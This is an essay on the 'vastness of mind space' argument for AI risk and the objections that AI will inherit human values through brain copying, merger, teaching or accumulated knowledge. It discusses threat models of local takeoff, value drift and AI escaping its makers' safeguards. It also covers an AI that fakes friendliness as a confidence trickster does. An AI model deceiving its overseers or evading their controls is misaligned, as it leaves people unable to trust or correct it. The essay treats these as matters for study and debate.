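# Descent and cultural-inheritance objections to the argument from the vastness of mind space

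## The mind-space argument and the step the objections attack

The mind-space argument starts from the set of all possible minds, which writers on AI risk call mind design space. That set is enormous, human minds make up a very small part of it, and few of the other minds in it would care about the things humans care about. So an AI will probably lack human values unless somebody deliberately and successfully gives it those values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known statements of the argument between 2006 and 2008. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed closely related ideas in a 2012 academic paper.

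The descent objection is that people will make these AIs out of what people already have, so the AIs will resemble human civilization much as offspring resemble their parents. The cultural-inheritance objection is the version in which the resemblance comes through human knowledge, practices, teaching or data. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel have all pressed some form of the descent objection, but they disagree about what gets passed down and how.

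### Mind design space

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) asks the reader to imagine a map in which a tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, a slightly larger circle around it holds all biological life, and the rest is "minds-in-general". The map lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, meaning anything that reliably produces complex, well-fitted results. That space includes natural selection, which is not a mind.

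Two years later Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, redrew the map with more regions. Humans are a dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be recognisably people. A wider volume holds posthuman minds, which are whatever a transhuman might grow up into, and possible AIs too odd to count even as posthuman lie beyond that.

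The 2006 chapter gives a biological reason for drawing humans as a dot. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten parts, each part depends on a different gene, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Then only one organism in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) has the complete working adaptation. Natural selection therefore cannot build complex machinery out of genes that only some members of a sexually reproducing species carry. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the same point with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to us, yet someone comparing their brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose.

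Humans and petunias both depend on ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years because so much else in the cell came to rely on it. Two AI designs need not share any such part, so Yudkowsky concludes that two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Phil Goetz, commenting on the 2008 post, thought this was a bad inference because ATP synthase is a building block, and shared building blocks are weak evidence that the finished things are similar. The word "the" appears in both *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu, but that does not make the play more like the menu than like foreign literature. His objection to the petunia comparison seems fair, but he agreed that the space of possible minds is very large.

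Yudkowsky uses the map mainly to deny that "AIs" form a natural class. Humans form one because we share a brain architecture, so knowing that something is human tells you a great deal about it. Knowing only that something is an AI tells you almost nothing. He quantifies this by considering only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly two to the trillionth power of these, a number with about 300 billion digits. Each is a chance for a claim that all such minds do something to be false, or for a claim that at least one does it to be true.

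He concludes only that we should not generalise over the whole space of possible minds, and should ask instead what a particular mind's makeup would cause it to do. By itself, this counts against confident forecasts of any kind, including the forecast that an AI will be hostile or indifferent. He needed a further argument to reach a prediction about AI.

### The antiprediction

That something more appears in Yudkowsky's December 2008 *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. An antiprediction sounds like a bold forecast but is a very weak claim, because it only denies something that was already improbable.

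His example is a man in the street whom a reporter asks about a new national lottery in Australia. The man puts his odds of winning at fifty-fifty, since either he wins or he doesn't. He is applying the Principle of Indifference, the rule that you should give outcomes equal probability if you have no reason to favour one over another. But he applies it to the two descriptions "win" and "not win" when he should apply it to the combinations of balls, of which one wins and many millions lose. "You won't win" may sound presumptuous to him, but saying it takes no inside knowledge. He gives a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes half the total probability because he is focusing on it.

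Yudkowsky thinks television aliens come from the same error. They have two arms, two legs, five fingers on each hand, and minds that are far too human. He takes the claim that real aliens will have no sense of humour to mean only that their minds lie outside the narrow region where humour occurs. The claim can sound oddly specific, as though minds had humour by default and the speaker were predicting its removal. Yudkowsky describes such statements as close to a maximum-entropy prior, the probability assignment that spreads belief as evenly as one's information allows. Replacing humour with human values, and the alien with an AI, gives the mind-space argument.

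The researcher Carl Shulman objected to the humour case in the comments. He argued that some traits are useful to many kinds of mind, and that if useful traits are common, humans probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, for example, helps any creature remember a poem if one word primes its memory for others that sound alike, even though rhyme looks like a quirk of our species. Another commenter answered that there are surely many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a mind with no social life would gain nothing from it. Both were now arguing about which processes would produce the trait rather than counting minds. They had to, because the number of possible outcomes doesn't determine the odds of each one. Rigging a lottery would change the odds without changing the number of combinations. Lottery operators take care to make every combination equally likely, but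 the making of an AI has no such safeguard.

### Three claims

It helps to separate three claims that the mind-space argument tends to run together:

1. Possible minds vary enormously.
2. Few possible minds share human values.
3. The AI that people actually build will probably not be one of those few.

Somebody who makes a descent objection can accept that minds vary and that human values are rare among them, and still reject the prediction about the AI that people build. The reason is that the share of possible minds with some property is a different quantity from the probability of that property given how the mind came about. Take M as the set of possible minds (those within a trillion bits, say) and V as the subset with human values. The share is the size of V divided by the size of M. The probability that matters is

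P(V | process) = the sum, over every mind m in V, of P(m | process),

where "process" stands for everything that goes into making the AI. The two quantities are equal if the process is equally likely to produce any mind in M, and otherwise they will agree only by coincidence. V could be one part in a billion billion of the space, and if the process puts nine-tenths of its probability inside V, the chance of human values is 90 per cent.

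The formula alone does not support the objection, since a process can just as well concentrate its probability outside V. Bostrom gives a reason to think it might. He says that an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This claim is about how AIs are made, so it would support the pessimistic prediction even if human values were fairly common in the space.

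Yudkowsky recognized this distinction from the beginning. In the 2006 chapter he points out that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program performs multiplication, but engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, bridge builders need only one design that they know will hold a 30-ton vehicle, not a way to predict whether an arbitrary structure would. So he agrees that a process can reach a tiny target region, and the process he trusts to do it is deliberate design by people who know what they are doing. His main disagreement with the descent objectors is over whether ancestry can do it too. A reader of the 2008 post came close to this point by asking whether Yudkowsky trusted human origins to be capable of producing all possible artificial intelligences.

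Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, is about possible agents, and he says explicitly that it does not stop anyone from predicting what particular agents will do. He gives three grounds for such predictions: the designers may be competent enough to install the goal they intend, the AI may inherit its motives from a human template, or its goals, whatever they are, may give it reasons to pursue common means such as staying in existence. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also separates the existence of agents with arbitrary goals from the human ability to build them. Even the ability to build such an agent does not make it probable that anyone will. Popular accounts pass over these distinctions more readily. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later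 book, warns against assuming that machines will think as we do, notes in a parenthesis that we will program their motivations, and then turns immediately to the vastness of the space of possible minds. The descent objection largely develops the point in that parenthesis.

Critics have read the argument as assuming that the AI we get will be a random draw from mind design space. The talk of lotteries and maximum-entropy priors encourages this reading, and Hanson came near it in his debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson described his opponent's view as being that if the makers of a dominant AI are unwise, the universe becomes a "vast random horror". Yudkowsky protested that Hanson's summary as a whole did not represent his views "even poorly", and two days later he set out a default case with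 no random draw. In this case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes cause value drift, a shift in what it wants. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee the effects of its own modifications, and from then on its values stay fixed, whatever they happen to be. A defender of the mind-space argument can therefore do without the random draw, but must then defend a causal story. Yudkowsky said that he was listing positions there and leaving the justification for later.

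### Takeoff, emulation, and what there is to inherit

The causal story depends heavily on local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Hanson took local takeoff to mean that a single AI goes from unimportant to world-dominating in roughly a week, which he thought was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky answered that a two-year takeoff would also be enough, since a 2 GHz processor core performs about 10^17 sequential operations in two years, compared with 10^15 in a week.

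The way AI takeoff happens affects how much human material goes into an AI and how much of it survives. Yudkowsky expected that a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, would be enough. An AI that rewrites its own design can lose what it inherited and move away from the human dot in mind space, even if it started close to it. If many AIs improve gradually in an economy that still includes people, human institutions have longer to influence them.

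A brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. It is the opposite extreme from a self-designed AI and the clearest case of inheritance. Bostrom accepts it as such a case but cautions that the copying, or later enhancement, could corrupt the original's values.

An AI could inherit knowledge of what humans value, human behaviour or human motives, and it could inherit any of these without the others. A confidence trickster, for example, knows what his victim cares about and behaves like a friend while the trick lasts, but he doesn't have a friend's motives.

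Yudkowsky illustrates knowledge without motive with old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The illustrator might defend such a cover by saying that the alien will notice that human skin is softer than a shell and then re-engineer itself to like soft skin, but an alien that likes shells has no wish to make that change, however much it learns about skin. Bostrom makes the general point with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, though he says the orthogonality thesis would survive if Hume were wrong. Yudkowsky also held in the 2008 debate that testing an AI's behaviour is not enough to guarantee that its makers have transmitted their values to it.

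An answer to the mind-space argument therefore needs a channel that carries motives, or else a reason why knowledge or behaviour would be enough. The channel must also be accurate, if Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile and that a copy with a small part missing could be worth very little. The proposed channels are these:

- **Brain copying and merger.** The AIs are copies or extensions of human brains, as Kurzweil expects.
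- **Accumulated knowledge and practice.** AIs take over the stock of skills, beliefs and habits that humanity has built up, which was Hanson's view in 2008.
- **Teaching.** People raise an AI somewhat as they raise a child, which is Goertzel's proposal.
- **Markets and law.** AIs grow up inside human institutions and have reasons to keep them going, a view Hanson developed later.
- **Training on human text.** An AI learns from an enormous body of human writing, as today's language models do.

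## Inheritance through brain copying and merger: Kurzweil's view

Roboticists and AI researchers were calling machines humanity's children well before Kurzweil tied the idea to values, and not all of them meant it to be reassuring. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularised the phrase with his book *Mind Children* (1988), and Hanson was still using it in 2023. Moravec compares the machines of his day to newborns that need constant care. He expects them to become as complex as people within a century and then surpass them, leaving humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

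These progeny inherit human culture. Moravec points out that people already depend on both their genes and a fast-growing inherited stock of information, which they keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, that stock can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. He writes that the robot at the end of this process matches people in thought and behaviour, though it may be quite inhuman in its "physical or mental detail". His machines therefore inherit knowledge and much behaviour, but their motives could be quite unlike ours.

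Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected engineers to supply the robots' motives. He predicted that robots of the 2010s would have conditioning modules, separate programs that make a robot more or less inclined to repeat its recent actions. A collision would discourage whatever the robot was doing, fast work would encourage it, and the owner could do either by saying "bad!" or "good!". Later, when robots run whole companies, he wants voters to require a built-in body of law modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He has few qualms about keeping such machines in permanent bondage. He argues that enslaving people takes force and indoctrination because they have inherited needs that work against it, whereas an engineer can build a robot that enjoys the role. On his account, these robots are safe because they did not inherit human motives. A 1995 *Wired*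 headline, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, announced that robots would displace us but "Will Love Us", though on Moravec's account engineers would have to build in that love.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) answers the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with yes, "but they will be our children". He argues that hearts are pumps and muscles are motors, so people will gradually learn to replace them with artificial parts, and eventually do the same with each part of the brain. He thinks it will then make little sense to talk about "us" and "them". But near the end he asks what our mind-children should know, how many we should make and who should decide their attributes. If somebody has to decide their attributes, ancestry has not settled them, and the parents have to act as designers, which is close to what Yudkowsky thinks is necessary.

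### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, turned the family tie into a reason to expect shared values. The Singularity of his title is a period in which technology changes so fast that it seems to break with all earlier history, and he expects people to go through it by joining their minds to machines. His reassurance about AI comes at the end of a short passage on "unfriendly" AI. Because AI will be embedded in our bodies and brains, "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

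1. Researchers will reach human-level AI largely by reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how its parts process information and getting computers to do the same.
2. People will put this AI into their own brains and bodies, and will build it into the institutions and infrastructure around them.
3. Whatever is part of us, or part of our society, reflects our values.
4. So AI will reflect our values.

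Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on its third step, which he partly secures by definition. He mentions in passing that he counts nonbiological intelligence derived from human civilization as still human. Calling a machine human does not change its goals, and under this definition even a machine that killed everybody would be human if people had built it.

He also opens his list of defences with a remark by the astronomer Seth Shostak, who says that we essentially come from goldfish and did not turn round and kill them all. Shostak adds that perhaps the AIs will feed us once a week. As an example of descent, this seems to favour the other side, because humans do descend from fish but did not inherit their interests, and we eat them in very large numbers.

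Kurzweil concedes that no absolute protection against strong AI (AI at or above the human level) is possible, and he asks who is to say that superhuman robots will stay friendly to "mere biological humans". For nanotechnology he endorses a safeguard called the broadcast architecture, which requires a self-replicating device to fetch its replication codes from a secure central server. He rejects this safeguard for AI because it relies on the devices being stupid. In his view no purely technical strategy can work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser one devised.

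He therefore mainly proposes fostering liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in today's society, so that the intelligence growing out of it will reflect them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes. His confident claim covers only the coming era in which biological and nonbiological intelligence work together under the values of their creators. For the postbiological era he expects to follow, when the machines are far stronger, he writes only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential".

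The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, disputed the claim that no technical strategy could work. He argued that one could work if it designed the greater intelligence not to *want* to get round the protections. Hibbard seems right about the logic. Kurzweil's reason applies to cages and codes, which a cleverer mind might defeat, but not to the choice of what that mind wants. Kurzweil's own optimism depends on the same distinction, because an AI that shared our values would not want to escape them.

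In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil restated his position in 2024, saying that AI is "not an alien invasion" because it is evolving from within us and will reflect our humanity. He places the language models Gemini and GPT-4 in a single line of tools that extend our bodies and minds, going back to the stick with which a hominid first reached a high branch. But a stick has no aims, so using one raises no problem about values. That problem arises only once a tool can pursue aims of its own, and earlier tools are a poor guide to that case.

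### Borrowing from a brain and copying one

Kurzweil mostly uses "reverse engineering the brain" to mean brain-inspired design, not brain emulation. He says the purpose is to understand the key information-processing methods of neurons and leave out their unwieldy biology. By 2005 researchers had modelled a couple of dozen brain regions, including the auditory regions and the cerebellum. They could replace millions or billions of neurons with equivalent algorithms that often needed much less computation.

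By his own figures, such a design would leave out nearly everything that distinguishes one adult from another. He puts the useful information in the human genome at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, of which perhaps two-thirds describes how the brain works. Describing the state of a mature brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, at least a hundred million times as much as the design. That information starts out largely random and becomes meaningful as the person learns. In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave before the book, Kurzweil accepts that a machine built on the brain's methods would still need an education, though he thinks it might complete a twenty-year course in a few weeks or days.

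Some human motives are part of the brain's design. Babies are born with hunger, fear and a need for company, and an AI that reproduced the whole design would include the mechanisms behind these motives. But engineers can copy only the parts they want. An AI with an excellent model of the auditory regions might hear as we do without caring about music or the person speaking.

Kurzweil's exchange with the zoologist Thomas Ray illustrates this, although neither was discussing values. Ray objected that the brain's structure and function are inseparable, since the blood that keeps the brain alive also delivers hormones that take part in its information processing. Kurzweil replied that hormones carry very little information and are easy to model, because a hormone's level in the blood adjusts many synapses at once. This answers the worry about feasibility, but it also means that a designer who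 wanted human pattern recognition could easily drop the hormones or set them quite differently. Since hormones play a large part in fear, attachment and aggression in people, this small design change would greatly alter the machine's motives. The savings in computation that Kurzweil reports also give developers a reason to leave out whatever the task does not need.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI will come by this route. Asked how his view of the Singularity differs from Kurzweil's, he told John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms discovered through neuroscience, any more than the first aeroplanes looked like birds. The analogy is helpful even if he is wrong about the history of AI. Aeroplanes and birds both have wings because both have to produce lift, but this gives us no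 reason to expect aeroplanes to share birds' other traits, such as nest-building.

Emulation supports Kurzweil's view much better, because copying a particular brain copies its content as well as its design. Bostrom calls this "predictability through inheritance", but he claims only that a mind created directly from a human template might keep the template's motives. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that a superhuman AI built by extending brain emulation would "at least begin with something like our values", in the words of *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of his argument.

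It is unclear how faithful the copy has to be. Minsky thought it would not need to be very exact, because each system in the body has evolved to be insensitive to most details of the smaller systems beneath it. Reproducing each part's important effects on the other parts should therefore be enough. Bostrom notes, however, that seemingly small differences between brains can be functionally profound. Both could be right, since a brain may tolerate most errors but be badly disrupted by a few. Errors in motives may be hard to spot. People would notice at once if a copy stammered or fell over, but they might not notice for years that it had lost a little of its sympathy for strangers.

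Kurzweil proposes a behavioural standard, a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test, which an upload passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from his. He says that an upload made from a slightly out-of-date scan of his brain would still pass. Passing is better evidence of an emulation's motives than of an arbitrary machine's. An arbitrary machine might fake friendliness as a confidence trickster does, but an upload would need extra machinery to fake being Kurzweil, while a working copy of his brain would talk the same way without pretence. Still, a conversation tests an upload in few of the situations it would meet, and in none where it has far more power than Kurzweil ever had.

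Enhancement could also change an emulation's values. Bostrom allows that an emulation might keep some of its human motives after people have made it superintelligent, but software minds could swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own architecture. He thinks agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals, because a future self that lacks those goals will not pursue them. But he observes that humans often seem happy to let their goals drift, perhaps because we don't know precisely what they are. If so, a faithful emulation would inherit this carelessness along with human values, and would be less able to protect them than an artificial agent with a clearly specified goal.

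Even if copies inherit human motives, those motives may not be safe enough. Moravec thought that people who turned themselves into robots would probably "remain humanly decent", because he saw no reason why anyone would choose to become a psychopath and because a reputation for decency is very useful to a being that lives for ever. But he also proposed requiring them to leave Earth. He feared that without restrictions, beings with arbitrary power and little accountability might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. Some people are already psychopaths without having chosen it, and an accurate copy of one would be a psychopath too.

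### Whether merger would come first

Merger largely removes the worry about copying, since the original brain is still there. An AI that works as part of somebody's mind could serve that person's aims much as their memory does. But merger protects us only if merged people arrive before independent AI becomes strong enough to decide what happens to everybody else.

Kurzweil's own dates put superhuman AI before the merger of brains with machines. In his 2024 restatement, AI reaches the human level by 2029 and immediately goes far beyond it. Robots the size of blood cells enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to additional digital neurons in the cloud only in the late 2030s. The earlier talk has the same order. In it, nonbiological intelligence overtakes the combined biological intelligence of humanity around 2030, and he describes educating human-level machines before he describes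 putting them in our brains. The 2024 dates leave a gap of roughly eight years, about four times the length of Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff.

The gap had puzzled Yudkowsky long before. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) recalls that Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the Singularity would not begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was just ordinary technological progress, with superhuman AI as one of its products.

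Yudkowsky was describing an opponent's view, and he did so unsympathetically. He also claimed that Kurzweil's outlook left no room for anyone to influence the outcome. That fits the 2005 book less well, since Kurzweil calls there for investment in defences and efforts to spread good values. But the message does show where the two disagree. If superhuman AI merely continues existing trends, people have the whole of the 2030s to merge with it, but if it can improve itself quickly, the decisive events could be over before the first implant.

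In the Horgan interview, Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to doubt that merger would win. Improving an old system from inside, while keeping it alive and working, is often harder than building a new one. He gives the example that cars had existed for a century before anyone could start to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and even that horse would lose a race to a car. Kurzweil partly agrees, since he thinks the biological brain's fixed architecture and slow chemical signals severely limit it. AI's progress since 2005 also supports Yudkowsky's argument. GPT-4 and Gemini, Kurzweil's own examples, run in data centres, and nobody has anything like the brain-to-cloud link he describes.

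If merger does happen in time, Kurzweil expects it to expand intelligence a millionfold, which would leave the original brain doing about a millionth of the thinking. Human motives could still keep their influence, because a small part of a mind can steer a large one. In Moravec's robot companies, immensely powerful reasoning modules make the plans while much simpler conditioning modules determine which outcomes are desirable. A merged person would be safe in the relevant sense if the old brain kept that steering role and the added part had no goals of its own. Kurzweil's "it will be us" assumes such an arrangement, but a person could merge just as thoroughly with an implant that had its own aims or learned to adjust its owner's.

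Hibbard also asked Kurzweil in 2005, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and everyone else later if the first group allowed it. He thought that without regulation, the gaps in intelligence between humans would grow larger than today's gap between humans and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts. Kurzweil says in the early talk that machines will seem like friendly "transcendent servants" to people who choose to stay biological, using a tiny fraction of their mental output to meet all of those people's needs. Such servants would have to care about people who have not merged with them, so those people cannot rely on the argument that AI will be *us* for protection.

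### Values from the surrounding society

Kurzweil's fallback argument is that AI will reflect our values because it will develop throughout our society. This argument doesn't depend on brains, but it needs a mechanism, since a society's products don't automatically reflect its ideals. Kurzweil suggests that in an open free market, technology advances in small steps that each have to win buyers' acceptance, which gives developers a reason to make products that embody widely held values.

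This could work well for faults that buyers can see and developers can later correct. But Kurzweil himself reports Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its makers must get it right the first time. Earlier in the same chapter, Kurzweil also writes that we cannot rely on trial and error to deal with existential risks, yet sellers in a market learn what people will accept by trial and error. Buyers also judge a product by how it behaves while they are using it, so their approval would reward an AI for acting as they like, whatever its motives.

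Hibbard also drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. People build and control them, so by Kurzweil's reasoning they reflect our values and need no regulation. Hibbard doubted that even Kurzweil would have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons to secretive government programmes. He noted that in October 2005 Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The comparison shows that a society can produce a dangerous technology that doesn't reflect what most of its people would want from it, though it is imperfect because a bomb has no values and its danger comes from its owners.

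Fostering tolerance in society might still help if tolerant people then build the AI, write its rules or choose what it learns from. Each of these routes could fail separately. For example, tolerant programmers may not know how to specify tolerance, and the public may have no say over what a company builds. Kurzweil does not choose between the routes. He also admits that people have reached no apparent consensus on what "our values" should be, so even an AI that accurately reflected its society would inherit its disagreements.

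## Inheritance through accumulated knowledge and practice: Hanson's view in 2008

Hanson thinks AIs will take after us because a capable mind consists mostly of things that earlier generations worked out, and redoing all that work would be impractical. His version of the descent objection therefore doesn't require joining machines to brains. Kurzweil never settled how a society's values would get into its machines. Hanson proposes that they get in through this inherited knowledge, a specific claim that his critics can test. He set out the argument in a few paragraphs of *Two Visions Of Heritage*, a post of 9 December 2008 from near the end of his debate with Yudkowsky. Most of the support for it comes from his other posts of that fortnight.

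### The heritage argument

Hanson uses "heritage" to mean all the innovations that have come down to us, in the design of cells, bodies and human minds, and in the habits and processes of hunting, farming and then industrial societies. He sorts these innovations into architecture, which is a system's most important and least modular features, and content, which is the many small features that people can add or swap one at a time. A library's cataloguing scheme, for example, is part of its architecture because changing it affects every shelf, whereas the books are content, since one can be added with almost no effect on the rest.

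The argument has three premises and a conclusion that Hanson leaves largely unstated:

1. Most of our heritage is content, which has piled up steadily through competition, while architectures change only now and then.
2. This content implicitly contains values as well as beliefs.
3. People will make AIs by moving content from human minds into new architectures, perhaps after they have made brain emulations.
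4. So AIs will carry much of our heritage, including many of our values.

The third premise comes from Hanson's reading of history. Older kinds of heritage grow more slowly than newer ones, so people switch to the newer kind when they can, as they did when they gave up hunting for farming. He thought that within a century we might similarly switch from biological brains to manufactured ones and become ems. Ems would rely far less on biology and on the habits of hunters and farmers, but still heavily on the design of the human mind and on industry. AIs with new architectures could come later and start with what was already in human heads.

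Hanson writes that our values should go on changing as heritage accumulates. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Hanson suggested that ems might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them were still alive, and he didn't find the prospect terrible. So his argument could show at most that our descendants will have values that grew out of ours by many small steps. This is weaker than Kurzweil's claim that AI will be us.

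### Cyc and the case for content

Hanson drew much of his confidence in the importance of accumulated knowledge from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Lenat then moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand into an enormous logical database. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on it.

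In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson explained that Lenat made the move because he had concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat thought people therefore had to enter knowledge by hand until a system had enough of it to ask questions, read and learn for itself. He and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that a project can get only so far by adjusting "empty AIR", meaning architecture, implementation and representation, before somebody has to supply the content. Hanson granted that people had many complaints about Cyc's design and that it seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense. But if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

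Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge to import. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count or check a few simple axioms, but he thought the rest was labels that meant something only to the people reading them. Hanson objected that the same treatment would wreck a person's ability to hold a conversation. It would, but a person who could no longer understand a word could still cook dinner and find her way home, because her knowledge, unlike Cyc's, is also connected to what she sees and does.

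Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on how a mind gets started. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. He said that cells, ecosystems and economies all need good content as well as good structure. Yudkowsky asked whether a baby gets raw data. Hanson replied that it does, but that its genes also lead it to expect certain patterns, and its parents direct its attention to useful things and tell it a great deal.

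By "content", Hanson meant anything within an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, not just facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, with less built in at the start. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about quantity, since Hanson thought that good starting assumptions would not get anyone far without "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

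Hanson also expected AI projects to share their content. New technologies tend to appear in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a few standards. Developers who keep to the standards can use each other's improvements, so those who start from scratch fall behind. Yudkowsky saw no sign of this in AI, where nobody could buy ready-made concepts to plug into a new system. He thought two AIs that had each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages, so he expected that redoing the learning would be easier for a new AI than borrowing the results.

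### Yudkowsky's answers

Hanson described the opposing view less carefully than his own. In his description, a team of geniuses builds an AI that reinvents everything using only its architecture and raw data. The AI can then erase the rest of our heritage more thoroughly than the biblical flood, sparing only what the team has told it to love. Yudkowsky complained that this misrepresented him and explained how in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He held that the makers of a Friendly AI, his name for an AI with reliably good values, should have it work out what the whole human species would want on reflection, as far as people's reflections support one another, and adopt that. They must not install their own values or philosophies. Hanson replied that a commitment to this procedure would still be a love chosen by the programmers, and that others might well resist it.

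Hanson's reply is fair but limited, and the correction matters to the argument about heritage because Yudkowsky's proposal is also a kind of inheritance. It would draw an AI's values from all of humanity, which arguably makes it a fuller inheritance than Hanson's. The two men disagreed about whether an AI would inherit human values without anyone arranging it.

On abilities, Yudkowsky held that intelligence is the capacity to learn many things, and that knowing many things is a result of it. He thought earlier AI researchers had gone wrong because people can recite facts much more easily than they can describe how they learn them. He counted the most important knowledge, such as knowing to look for causes, as part of the architecture. A well-designed mind would therefore need less data and computing than a human does, though it would still need some. If he was right, a project could leave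 out most of the content humans have accumulated and let its AI rebuild whatever it needed.

In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky guessed that he and Hanson disagreed because Hanson treated the agents in his forecasts as black boxes, without looking at how their minds worked. By his account, Hanson assumed that these agents would resemble humans, except that they would be more numerous and cost less to build, teach and run. The future would then look like the present with a much faster-growing economy. Yudkowsky wanted to ask what happens when somebody makes the brain bigger, speeds it up or redesigns it. He noted that human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. He also argued that a larger population is no substitute for a better mind, since a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of ours but four chimpanzees don't equal one human.

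Hanson was surprised by this, because people usually complain that economists put too little humanity into their models. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* he compares economists to physicists who treat a mass as a single point, and says that to a first approximation economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. He also thought his approach already covered redesign, because AIs could buy and sell improved parts of minds. He said the question they had been debating was exactly how easily anyone could improve those parts.

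That seems a reasonable defence of his forecasts about growth, but it does not help the heritage argument. Economists choose what the agents in their models want, so the models can't show that real AIs would inherit human desires. Hanson himself says that economists usually assume, for simplicity, that agents have selfish, material and stable desires. Yudkowsky granted that AIs would be more like economic agents than humans are, apart from their capacity to expand and redesign themselves, but this is not very comforting if economic agents are usually assumed to be selfish.

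### How takeoff bears on inheritance

Whether an AI could discard its human heritage depends a great deal on whether it develops alone. In a local takeoff, the leading AI would need little from outside. It could relearn physics or engineering from data and lose nothing, because testing beliefs against the world exposes errors and so pushes different learners towards the same answers. Desires aren't corrected in the same way. An AI that worked out medicine for itself would learn how to cure a fever and how to cause one, but it couldn't learn from biology which to do. So a lone AI could discard our books, rebuild the knowledge in them and never recover the concern for people that led humans to write them.

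Hanson imagines a large community of AI developers who have paying customers and mostly follow common standards. Their AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and the more they have, the faster they gain more. An AI that threw away its inheritance would fall behind its rivals, much as a firm would if it refused to use anyone else's software.

Hanson accepted that such an economy could grow very fast, but he doubted that a single project could leave all the others behind. In a later summary of his views, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he expects the world economy to go through a transition lasting about a decade, some time in the next few centuries. It might then double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now.

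His post *Wrapping Up* quantifies this doubt. Twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together improve it about a millionfold, which he thought was far too little for a local takeoff. He estimated that a takeoff of that kind would require more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or at least sixty doublings. He saw no evidence of so many powerful insights close together in either AI research or the evolution of the brain.

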